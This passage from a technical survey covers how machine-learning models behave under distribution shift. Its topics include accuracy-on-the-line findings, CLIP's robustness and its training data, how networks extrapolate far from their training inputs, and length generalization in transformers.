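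The line also appears outside ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several tasks and compared their accuracy on the original and shifted data. The table shows R², the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that a straight line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
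| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixel noise | 0.44 |

In the first four rows, changing the architecture, the settings, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line but rarely away from it. Older methods, such as labelling an image by its nearest neighbours, often followed the same line as neural networks.

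The fit is best when both accuracies are on a *probit* scale. This replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Recht and colleagues showed how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty t, each model has a skill s, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, then

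Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − m) / √(v + 1)

For any such test set, this quantity increases linearly with s, so plotting one test set's results against another's must also give a straight line. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since it assumes that images have the same order of difficulty for every model.

A weaker version of that assumption is enough. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) reports that more accurate models mostly get the same images right as less accurate ones, plus some more. It measures how often the less accurate of two models is right about an image that the more accurate one gets wrong. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made errors independently, this would happen on 14% of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, it happened on less than 9% of images for every pair and less than 5% for about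 three quarters of the pairs.

Mania and Sra proved that models whose errors are fully nested in this way must stay near a line unless the shift is large. Take three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a shift as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 by their measure. The middle model ends up at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two if the errors are nested, but it can be 16 points away if they are independent. A larger shift could move even nested models far from the line. For example, if it made the images that only the weakest model gets wrong four times as common, the accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%.

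The line is therefore evidence that the same images are difficult for different models, but the models can still have learned different functions. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets, for example, had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet but gave different labels to half its images. Two models can both misclassify an image but give it different labels. Nearest-neighbour methods can also lie on the same line as neural networks, so a shared line doesn't show that two models process images similarly.

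### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also derived the line for a simple case that helps explain some of the exceptions. Two classes of inputs are scattered equally in all directions around the points μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. A shift moves μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and multiplies σ by γ. For a linear classifier with weights in the direction u, also of length 1,

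Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + β(u · Δ)/(γσ)

The first term on the right gives the line, and the second is the deviation from it. If Δ is random and there are many inputs, u · Δ is close to zero, for the same reason that random pixel changes hardly affect a linear classifier. An adversary who knows u can choose Δ to make u · Δ equal −1. This helps explain why ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on many new datasets but not accuracy under attack.

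The derivation also assumes that the data keep the same pattern of variation. Random pixel noise breaks this assumption because it varies equally in all directions, while real images vary much more in some directions than others. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The clearest exception among natural shifts was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. One possible cause is that many images come from the same slides and so resemble one another, which would make the test set effectively smaller.

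The way images are chosen can also make the relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on a shifted test set nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and it was hard mainly for models similar to that one. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

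Sometimes the line slopes downwards, so models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong training labels can cause this when combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. For linear classifiers, they prove when wrong labels and nuisance features lead to a large error after the shift. Shortcut features can make a downward slope more likely by drawing a model away from the more complex features that matter.

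### Predicting accuracy without labels

Where models' accuracies on familiar and new data fall along a line, a developer can choose the best model for the new data by its accuracy on familiar data. Estimating its accuracy on the new data requires labelled examples from the new source, unless the developer already knows the line for that shift. Several methods try to estimate this accuracy without those labels. One uses familiar data to set a confidence threshold, then predicts that accuracy will equal the share of new images on which the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. Another bases its estimate on how often different models agree.

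*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, including photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and groups of people who were rare in training. Most of the methods ranked results well when the shift was synthetic damage, which earlier studies had mostly tested, but they generally failed on natural shifts. A method that works on blurred and noisy images may therefore give little warning when a model fails at a new hospital.

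### CLIP leaves the line

CLIP seemed to avoid the usual drop. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's list is more similar to its own caption's list than to those of other captions in the same batch.

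To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a banana" for each class, and CLIP selects the class whose phrase is most similar to the image. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which is called *zero-shot* classification.

Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, their accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. The advantage was mainly limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on the other kinds of shift it tested.

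Radford and colleagues then fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's image features, using the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness. The new classifier had apparently learned patterns that help mainly on photographs collected like ImageNet's.

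### Captions or data?

CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of written phrases in testing, and the loss function.

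To separate the effect of captions from that of images, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one set of models on these images with the text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. When accuracy on the shifted test sets was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both sets of models fell on roughly the same line, far below the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

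Fang and colleagues also ran the comparison in the other direction, using YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They first trained a network on the photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

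| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then simple class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model's effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although it had no language network. Changing the written phrases made no real difference, and neither did training on ImageNet with loss functions similar to CLIP's. Earlier work by Taori, Miller and their colleagues had ruled out the number of images as the cause. That left the distribution of the training images as the main cause. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers train on varied web images without paying people to label them.

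Robust and non-robust CLIP models also differ internally. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez et al., 2023) found that in many robust models, a few values in the image network's output were far larger than the rest. None of the non-robust models had these large values, including those trained on ImageNet pictures with captions. But fine-tuned models lost the large values while keeping some robustness, so the values may be a sign of robustness but don't explain it.

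### CLIP without drawings or paintings

Fang and colleagues did not establish which property of the web images mattered. CLIP might have learned to recognize objects in any style from a great variety of photographs, or it might do well on sketches because it had trained on so many of them.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by removing such images from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They started with LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates, and labelled 19,000 by hand as natural, as renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest and kept only the images classified with high confidence. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also filtered the test sets, because some of those mixed styles as well.

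They trained CLIP from scratch on three datasets of 57 million images each.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when they were left out of training, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The filter had also removed many ambiguous images, such as photographs with large drawn elements, and their absence could have caused the drop. The third dataset controls for this possibility, and adding clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy.

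Renditions made up only about 8% to 14% of LAION-200M, so the random sample probably contained between 4.5 and 8 million of them. The model trained on natural images did far better than chance on renditions, but its accuracy may slightly overstate how well it generalizes, because the researchers set their filter to be right about 98% of the time. Up to a million or so of the 57 million images may therefore not have been purely natural.

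CLIP also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them when its training set contained more natural images. On natural test sets such as ObjectNet, CLIP trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on all kinds of images. Training on varied photographs therefore seems to help with new photographs, but much less with drawings.

The relative loss on renditions was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the loss to persist in larger sets, though they had too few purely natural images to check.

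### Robust compared with what?

Whether CLIP counts as robust also depends on the baseline dataset. Effective robustness is usually measured relative to ImageNet accuracy, which suits models trained on ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues that also used YFCC-15M as a baseline and found that none of the models examined, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. Part of CLIP's apparent advantage may therefore come from using ImageNet as the baseline when only its rivals had trained on it.

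Measured robustness also depends on the formula. Some researchers divide shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy instead of comparing it with a fitted line. On the ImageNetV2 line, a model with 70% ordinary accuracy keeps 82% of it, and a model with 80% keeps 86%. The second model looks more robust by this ratio, but both have an effective robustness of zero by Taori and colleagues' definition.

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. Some started from a pretrained network's weights, while others started from random weights and learned to copy only its attention patterns. The copying networks at first seemed less robust, but a rule based on ordinary accuracy had stopped their training early. With full training, the difference fell below the preset threshold for two of three random seeds. As the networks trained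 longer, their robustness rose when measured by the ratio but fell when measured against a fitted line. A comparison of robustness can therefore depend on when training stops and how the researcher defines it.

### What is still out of distribution for a model trained on the web?

Renditions such as drawings make up only about 1% of ImageNet, so a pencil sketch of a banana is unusual for a network trained only on that dataset. A model trained on web images has seen millions of drawings, so a test on sketches may differ from its training data only in the proportion of sketches, and every test image could lie within the support of the training distribution.

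Removing copies of the test images does not solve this. Radford and colleagues looked for overlap between CLIP's training data and 35 test sets and found a median of 2.2%, which hardly affected accuracy. In an earlier study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled test images. CLIP still did well, which seemed to show real generalization. But when they later applied their style classifiers to the reduced dataset, they found at least 11 million renditions. They call this *domain contamination*, meaning that the training data contain no copy of the test image but many other images of the same kind. Testing on photographs taken after training has the same limitation, because a new photograph of a familiar kind is still in distribution.

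Some kinds of image are rare even on the web. CLIP read printed text well but scored only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, less than a simple linear classifier trained on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of generalization and instead relies on training data so varied that every test is in distribution. They called this "a naive assumption".

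Whether an image is out of distribution therefore depends on the model's training data, which outsiders often can't inspect. OpenAI, for example, did not release the images it used to train the original CLIP. Researchers can address this by training their own models on data they control, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, or by searching the training data for images similar to the test images. Without one of these checks, a high score on sketches could mean either that a model learned to recognize shapes from photographs or that it learned to recognize sketches from other sketches.

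## What networks predict far from their training inputs

An experimenter can test a network that takes numerical inputs as far outside its training range as they like. Its output there depends partly on what it learned and partly on what kind of function its architecture can compute.

### Straight lines beyond the data

For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its total along unchanged, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies inputs by fixed numbers and adds them up, so its output is

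f(x) = Wx + b

W and b depend on which units are active. Inputs that activate the same units form a region with flat sides, and the function is linear within it. A finite network has finitely many regions.

Each linear region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A straight path away from the origin therefore can't return to a region it has left, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives this argument.

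Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −3 and 3, and its last linear piece has slope 6, the slope of the true curve at 3. Beyond 3 it predicts 6x − 9, so at x = 10 it predicts 51, while the right answer is 100. The error is (x − 3)², so it keeps growing as x increases.

Rocha and colleagues trained networks with different kinds of units on this task, and all of them fitted the training range almost exactly. One network used GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. Far from the data, its output followed lines with slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, and at x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The type of unit determined the general shape of each curve, and the learned weights determined its slope or height.

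More data within the range does not solve this. Rocha and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with at most 12 bends on 5 to 150 points. With more points, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly improved the placement of the bends.

A ReLU network extrapolates |x| almost perfectly if its training range includes the bend at zero, because |x| is a straight line on each side. This is weak evidence that the network learned |x| better than x², because in both cases it extends its outermost linear pieces, which is correct only for |x|.

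### How soon the line begins, and when it is right

Counting regions shows only that a network eventually becomes linear, not how soon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope in any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became linear almost immediately. Straight lines fitted to them just outside the training range had an R² above 0.99.

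The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. On average over its random starting weights, such a network's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The similarity function K, called the *neural tangent kernel*, depends on the architecture and how the weights are initialized. The training data determine the numbers cᵢ.

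As the theorem suggests, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they could extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear in every direction from the origin.

Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough examples, if the training support includes points in every direction from the origin. If the training examples of 2x include only positive numbers, 2 · ReLU(x) fits them equally well but gives zero for every negative number. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs had the same sign in all the training examples. They suggest that shortcut features cause a similar problem, since training data in which camels appear only in deserts lack some combinations of features.

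A network's prediction can depend on an input's position relative to the origin as well as its distance from the training data. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) analyzes an infinitely wide network whose training data lie extremely far from the origin. In this limit, the network's prediction near the origin is quadratic instead of linear. A finite ReLU network can only approximate this curve with linear pieces.

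### Why graph networks can follow an algorithm

A graph neural network processes nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. At each step, a small feedforward network computes a message from each neighbour of a node, and the node combines these messages. Some graph networks work on graphs much larger than those in training, which seems odd if their components can extrapolate only linear functions.

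Xu and colleagues explain this with the shortest-path problem. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the shortest known distance d to each node u:

d(u) = min over neighbours v of [ d(v) + length of the edge from v to u ]

Suppose one neighbour is at distance 4 with an edge of length 3, and another is at distance 2 with an edge of length 6. The two routes have lengths 7 and 8, so the new distance is 7. If the architecture takes the minimum of the messages, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear, so what it learns also works for much longer edges. If the architecture adds the messages instead, the small network has to reproduce the effect of the minimum, which is nonlinear. In the experiments, graph networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well to new graphs, and those that summed the messages did not.

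Changing the input can also improve extrapolation. To predict how objects move under gravity, a network has to compute a force that depends nonlinearly on the distances between them. Xu and colleagues calculated this nonlinear part in advance and included it in the input for each pair of objects. The networks then extrapolated better to unfamiliar masses and distances, even though the addition contained no new information.

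They proved their explanation only for a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. The training graphs mattered here too. For instance, networks did worse when trained only on cycles, in which every node has exactly two neighbours.

A graph network that finds shortest paths in larger graphs has therefore learned only part of the algorithm. Its ability to handle longer edges is evidence that it learned to add distances, but its designers built in the repeated updates and the operation that takes the minimum.

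### A layer that limits the output

*Layer normalization*, a standard part of transformers, rescales a layer's values separately for each input to give them a fixed average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded however large the input is. Normalization does this by keeping K(x, xᵢ) bounded. Without it, K can grow without limit as x grows, and for some training sets the output does too.

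Researchers trained small networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic curve. Outside the training range, the networks without normalization continued in straight lines, while those with it soon levelled off. Levelling off prevents absurdly large outputs but doesn't make them correct, and it was wrong for the straight-line data.

The architecture alone does not guarantee this limit. Ziomek and colleagues showed that a network with layer normalization can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Their guarantee depends on training the network by gradient descent from random starting weights, which avoids such weights.

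### Confidence that grows with the input

A classifier gives each class a score sₖ and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Far enough along any straight line from the origin, the class scores of a ReLU network change linearly. The score with the highest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%, and a margin of 5 gives 99.3%.

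Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights in the final region. To test it, they multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network was 99.9% confident about each one. They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, using a search like PGD to find the image near each noise image on which the network was most confident. The table shows the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

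| Training data | Ordinary training | Training for low confidence on noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The special training usually delayed high confidence but could not prevent it. The theorem applies to any weights that meet its condition, even random weights before training. Near-certainty about an enormous input is therefore a property of the architecture and is weak evidence of what a network has learned. The class the network predicts does depend on the learned weights, as does how much the input has to grow before the network is nearly certain.

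Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images. Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 73.8% on photographs of classrooms. Complete uncertainty would mean a confidence of 10% in each of the ten classes.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

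Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this fall in confidence is part of a broader pattern. As inputs become less familiar, predictions tend to approach the *optimal constant solution*, the best single answer for a network that can't see its input:

f* = the value of f that minimizes (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

The prediction that networks tend toward far from their training inputs depends on the loss. With the usual classification loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10. With squared error, it is the average training label. For a network that predicts both a value and its uncertainty, it is the average and spread of all the training labels.

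Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, skin images, faces and product reviews. They used three loss functions, with convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The *OOD score* is the average probability this classifier assigns to test examples being from the test set. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

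Predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution as the OOD score rose, fairly consistently across the datasets and losses. Uncertainty estimates also rose in the networks that produced them, so the drift was not just all outputs shrinking towards zero.

A high OOD score doesn't always mean that a test set is difficult. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set containing only one familiar kind of training example would be easy to recognize and could still get a high score. The evidence from product reviews also needs some caution, because the researchers made that shift larger by keeping only misclassified reviews from new users. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

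### How unfamiliar inputs lose their influence

Each layer receives a feature vector φ from the layer before and calculates Wφ + b. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those of the training examples' feature vectors. Suppose one row of W is (3, 0). A familiar input with features (2, 0) produces 6, while an unfamiliar input with features (1.2, 1.6), a vector of the same length, produces only 3.6. If five layers each lost 40% of the signal, about 8% would remain. The biases are the same for every input, so they would increasingly determine the output.

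Kang and colleagues found each part of this process in networks that classified rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the shift grew, the features matched the main directions of the weights less well, and Wφ became smaller in the later layers. When they calculated the output from a late layer's biases alone, without any signal from the input, it was close to the optimal constant solution. The features also shrank in an ImageNet network given sketches and in smaller networks with and without normalization.

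They offer a partial theoretical explanation of why the biases produce this constant. In a simplified network with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. If these examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which the theory does not guarantee, the bias approximates the best constant guess.

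The constant therefore depends on the training labels and the loss function. The drift shows that a particular network no longer responds strongly to the features it used in training.

Developers can make use of the drift by choosing a loss whose best constant guess is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant estimate of the reward for choosing any given class is

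0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Declining is better, and the networks did decline more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never did.

### Inputs that strengthen the features

Adversarial inputs were an exception. Kang and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary test digits, but the predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution. The features became larger throughout the network instead of smaller. This may be because the attack changes the image in directions that match the weights.

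Another exception came from networks that estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant, but *impulse noise*, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away from it. The estimated ages rose as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, this exception is better evidence of what the networks learned than the general drift is, because it points to a specific feature they used.

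### Does the input grow, or become a different kind of thing?

The two findings seem to conflict, since Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches certainty far from the data, while Kang and colleagues found that predictions become more cautious. The difference is easier to see from how much a list of features φ contributes to a score with weights w:

w · φ = ‖w‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos(angle between them)

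Multiplying an input by a large number eventually increases ‖φ‖ while the angle approaches a fixed value, so the score grows. Replacing a photograph with a sketch keeps the pixel values in the same range but tends to widen the angle, which shrinks the contribution to the score. A network can therefore make overconfident predictions on very large inputs and low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar kinds of images.

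Rocha and colleagues emphasize the type of network instead. Their x² networks had few inputs, no normalization and no limit on the output, all of which allow predictions to diverge. Softmax probabilities can't exceed 100%, and normalization can limit the values inside a network. The type of network accounts for the x² example, but Hein and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both studied CIFAR-10 classifiers with softmax outputs, so the type of change in the input must matter as well.

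Factors other than input size can also produce high confidence. Hein and colleagues clipped the pixel values of their enlarged noise images to the valid range, and ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them. FGSM and impulse noise also moved predictions away from the constant without making the images much larger. Predictions depend more directly on whether a change strengthens or weakens the features that a network relies on, and researchers may have to look inside the network to find out.

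A cautious prediction can still depend on the image. In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) left one class out of training, tested networks on images of that class, and counted how often the networks chose the label of the nearest training image, measured by pixel distance. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks chose that label for 24% of the images and adversarially trained ones for 34% to 37%, compared with about 11% for guessing among the nine remaining classes. These results are compatible with drift towards a constant, because the probabilities can become more equal while the most likely class still varies with the input.

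Almost all of these images were further from the nearest training image than that training image's closest known adversarial example was. Adversarial training had therefore changed the networks' predictions well outside the perturbation balls around the training images.

### When a guarantee is possible

Extrapolation can be reliably correct only if the target function satisfies some condition that connects its values inside and outside the training range. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) assume that the target function is *holomorphic*. Roughly, a power series gives the function's exact values near every point in a region that extends beyond the training range and into the complex numbers. If two holomorphic functions agree exactly throughout an interval, they agree throughout any connected region that contains the interval and where both are holomorphic. The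 assumption excludes a function that is zero throughout the training range and then rises in a straight line, because that function has a corner.

Agreement is never exact in practice, and tiny errors can grow quickly outside the training range. For example, one polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 for x from −1 to 1 but reaches about 7,600 at x = 1.5. Adding a thousandth of it to a correct prediction would hardly matter during training but would cause an error of about 7.6 at x = 1.5. Adcock and colleagues control such errors, and so keep the extrapolation stable, by limiting how complex the model can be for a given amount of data.

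Their theory covers functions of very many variables, each between −1 and 1 in training, and requires the function to become smoother in the later variables. The test inputs must lie in a larger box, where variable i ranges from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ. With m training examples, the largest error anywhere in the box is, with high probability, at most about

C · (m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p) + a term for noise in the labels

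C is a constant that depends on the function and the box, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller p means the error falls faster as data are added. The guarantee holds for every test distribution inside the box, even one entirely outside the training range.

How far the box can extend depends on the function's smoothness. If every variable has the same limit ω, the condition is

ω + √(ω² − 1) < (1 + S)^(p/(2 − p))

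where S is larger for smoother functions. Suppose S = 1 and the function is smooth enough for p = 0.5. The error then falls roughly as 1/m, but the box can extend only 2.7% beyond the training range. Using p = 0.8 for the same function allows an 11% extension, but the guaranteed error falls only as 1/m^0.25. Sixteen times as much data would then halve it.

In experiments, extrapolation worked further out than the theoretical guarantees cover. For one test function, the guarantee ended at ω = 1.343, but the error of a polynomial method still fell with more data at ω = 1.8. Ordinary tanh networks also improved with more data on a function that models a circuit. With m training samples, their error fell roughly as 1/m^0.40 inside the training range and as 1/m^0.19 when the test range was 30% wider.

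The theorem applies to specially built networks, whose hidden weights can take only certain values that make the network behave like a polynomial. The designer also has to know the size of the box in advance. The ordinary networks in the experiments had neither advantage, and it is an open question why they did so well.

This is also why the guarantee does not ensure that the ReLU network that learned x² between −3 and 3 will follow the curve outside that range. The function is as smooth as the theory could require, and a designer could build a ReLU network that follows it closely over a wider range. But nothing in ordinary training on the narrower range favors that network over one that continues in a straight line.

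## Longer inputs and the algorithms that transformers learn

Inputs can also fall outside the training range by being longer than any in training, and tests on such inputs are especially informative about which algorithm a network has learned. The school method for adding numbers works for any number of digits. A network that has learned a method like this from short sums should also get longer ones right, whereas a rule tied to the trained lengths will fail. Researchers call correct performance on these longer inputs *length generalization*, and they mostly study it in transformers.

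### How position can break a sum

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or digits, and represents each as a list of numbers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A head scores each earlier position, converts the scores to weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately.

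The value of a digit depends on its place, so the network also needs information about position. An *absolute position encoding* adds a learned list of numbers to each token, with a different list for each position.

Suppose every training sum adds two three-digit numbers, as in 347+285. The units digits are always at positions 3 and 7, so a network can find them by position alone. In 1347+2285, those positions hold a tens digit and a hundreds digit, so the same rule adds the wrong digits. The longer sum and its answer also reach positions that never occurred in training, so the encodings of those positions are still random.

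Transformers can lose accuracy at unfamiliar distances between tokens even when every position is familiar. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested other delays in a window of the same total length. The networks were accurate at familiar delays but less so outside that range. Those with RoPE, the position encoding most common in large language models, did worst. Networks with no position encoding did best; they can still infer order because each position receives information only from earlier ones.

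No choice of position encoding is best for every task. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256, using 27 combinations of network size and position encoding. On the task with parentheses nested to any depth, only a network without position encoding succeeded. Relative encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, worked when the task was to find what had followed an earlier copy of the current token.

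### Tasks with short programs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers will generalize on. They started from RASP, a programming language in which each line corresponds to a step that a transformer can carry out. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that seem hard to learn. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

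They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize in length if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can represent the solution for all lengths.
- The solution has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

For example, one task is to count from one number to another. A program can look up the final number, compare it with the latest output, and stop if they match or add one if they don't. None of these steps depends on the length of the count. The table shows how transformers did on this and other tasks.

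| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Almost perfect up to length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy a list without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copy a list made of two symbols | None found | Failed |
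| Add two numbers | None found | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Decide whether the number of 1s is odd or even (parity) | None found | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

Untrained position encodings can't explain these failures, because Zhou and colleagues trained on every position by filling the input window with many examples and shifting them at random.

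Changing the tasks gives more convincing evidence. Addition is hard to write in RASP-L partly because the program has to find matching digits by position. Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit to mark its place, so 54 + 37 became a5b4+a3b7. They also had the network write the answer from right to left, which lets it work out each carry from the digit it has just written. Most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum.

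With the answer in the usual order, the program is much longer, and networks failed on these long carries. They succeeded once the training data included more sums with long carries, consistent with the third condition. Networks could learn parity when they wrote down after each 1 whether the count so far was odd or even. But writing out steps lowered performance on finding the most frequent symbol, for which Zhou and colleagues designed steps that look natural to people but need a more complicated program.

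The conjecture predicts a network's behaviour but doesn't require the network to contain the program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for such programs by rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs and using interventions to find a small part that was enough to do the task. In networks that generalized to longer inputs, this part was often a simple, readable program.

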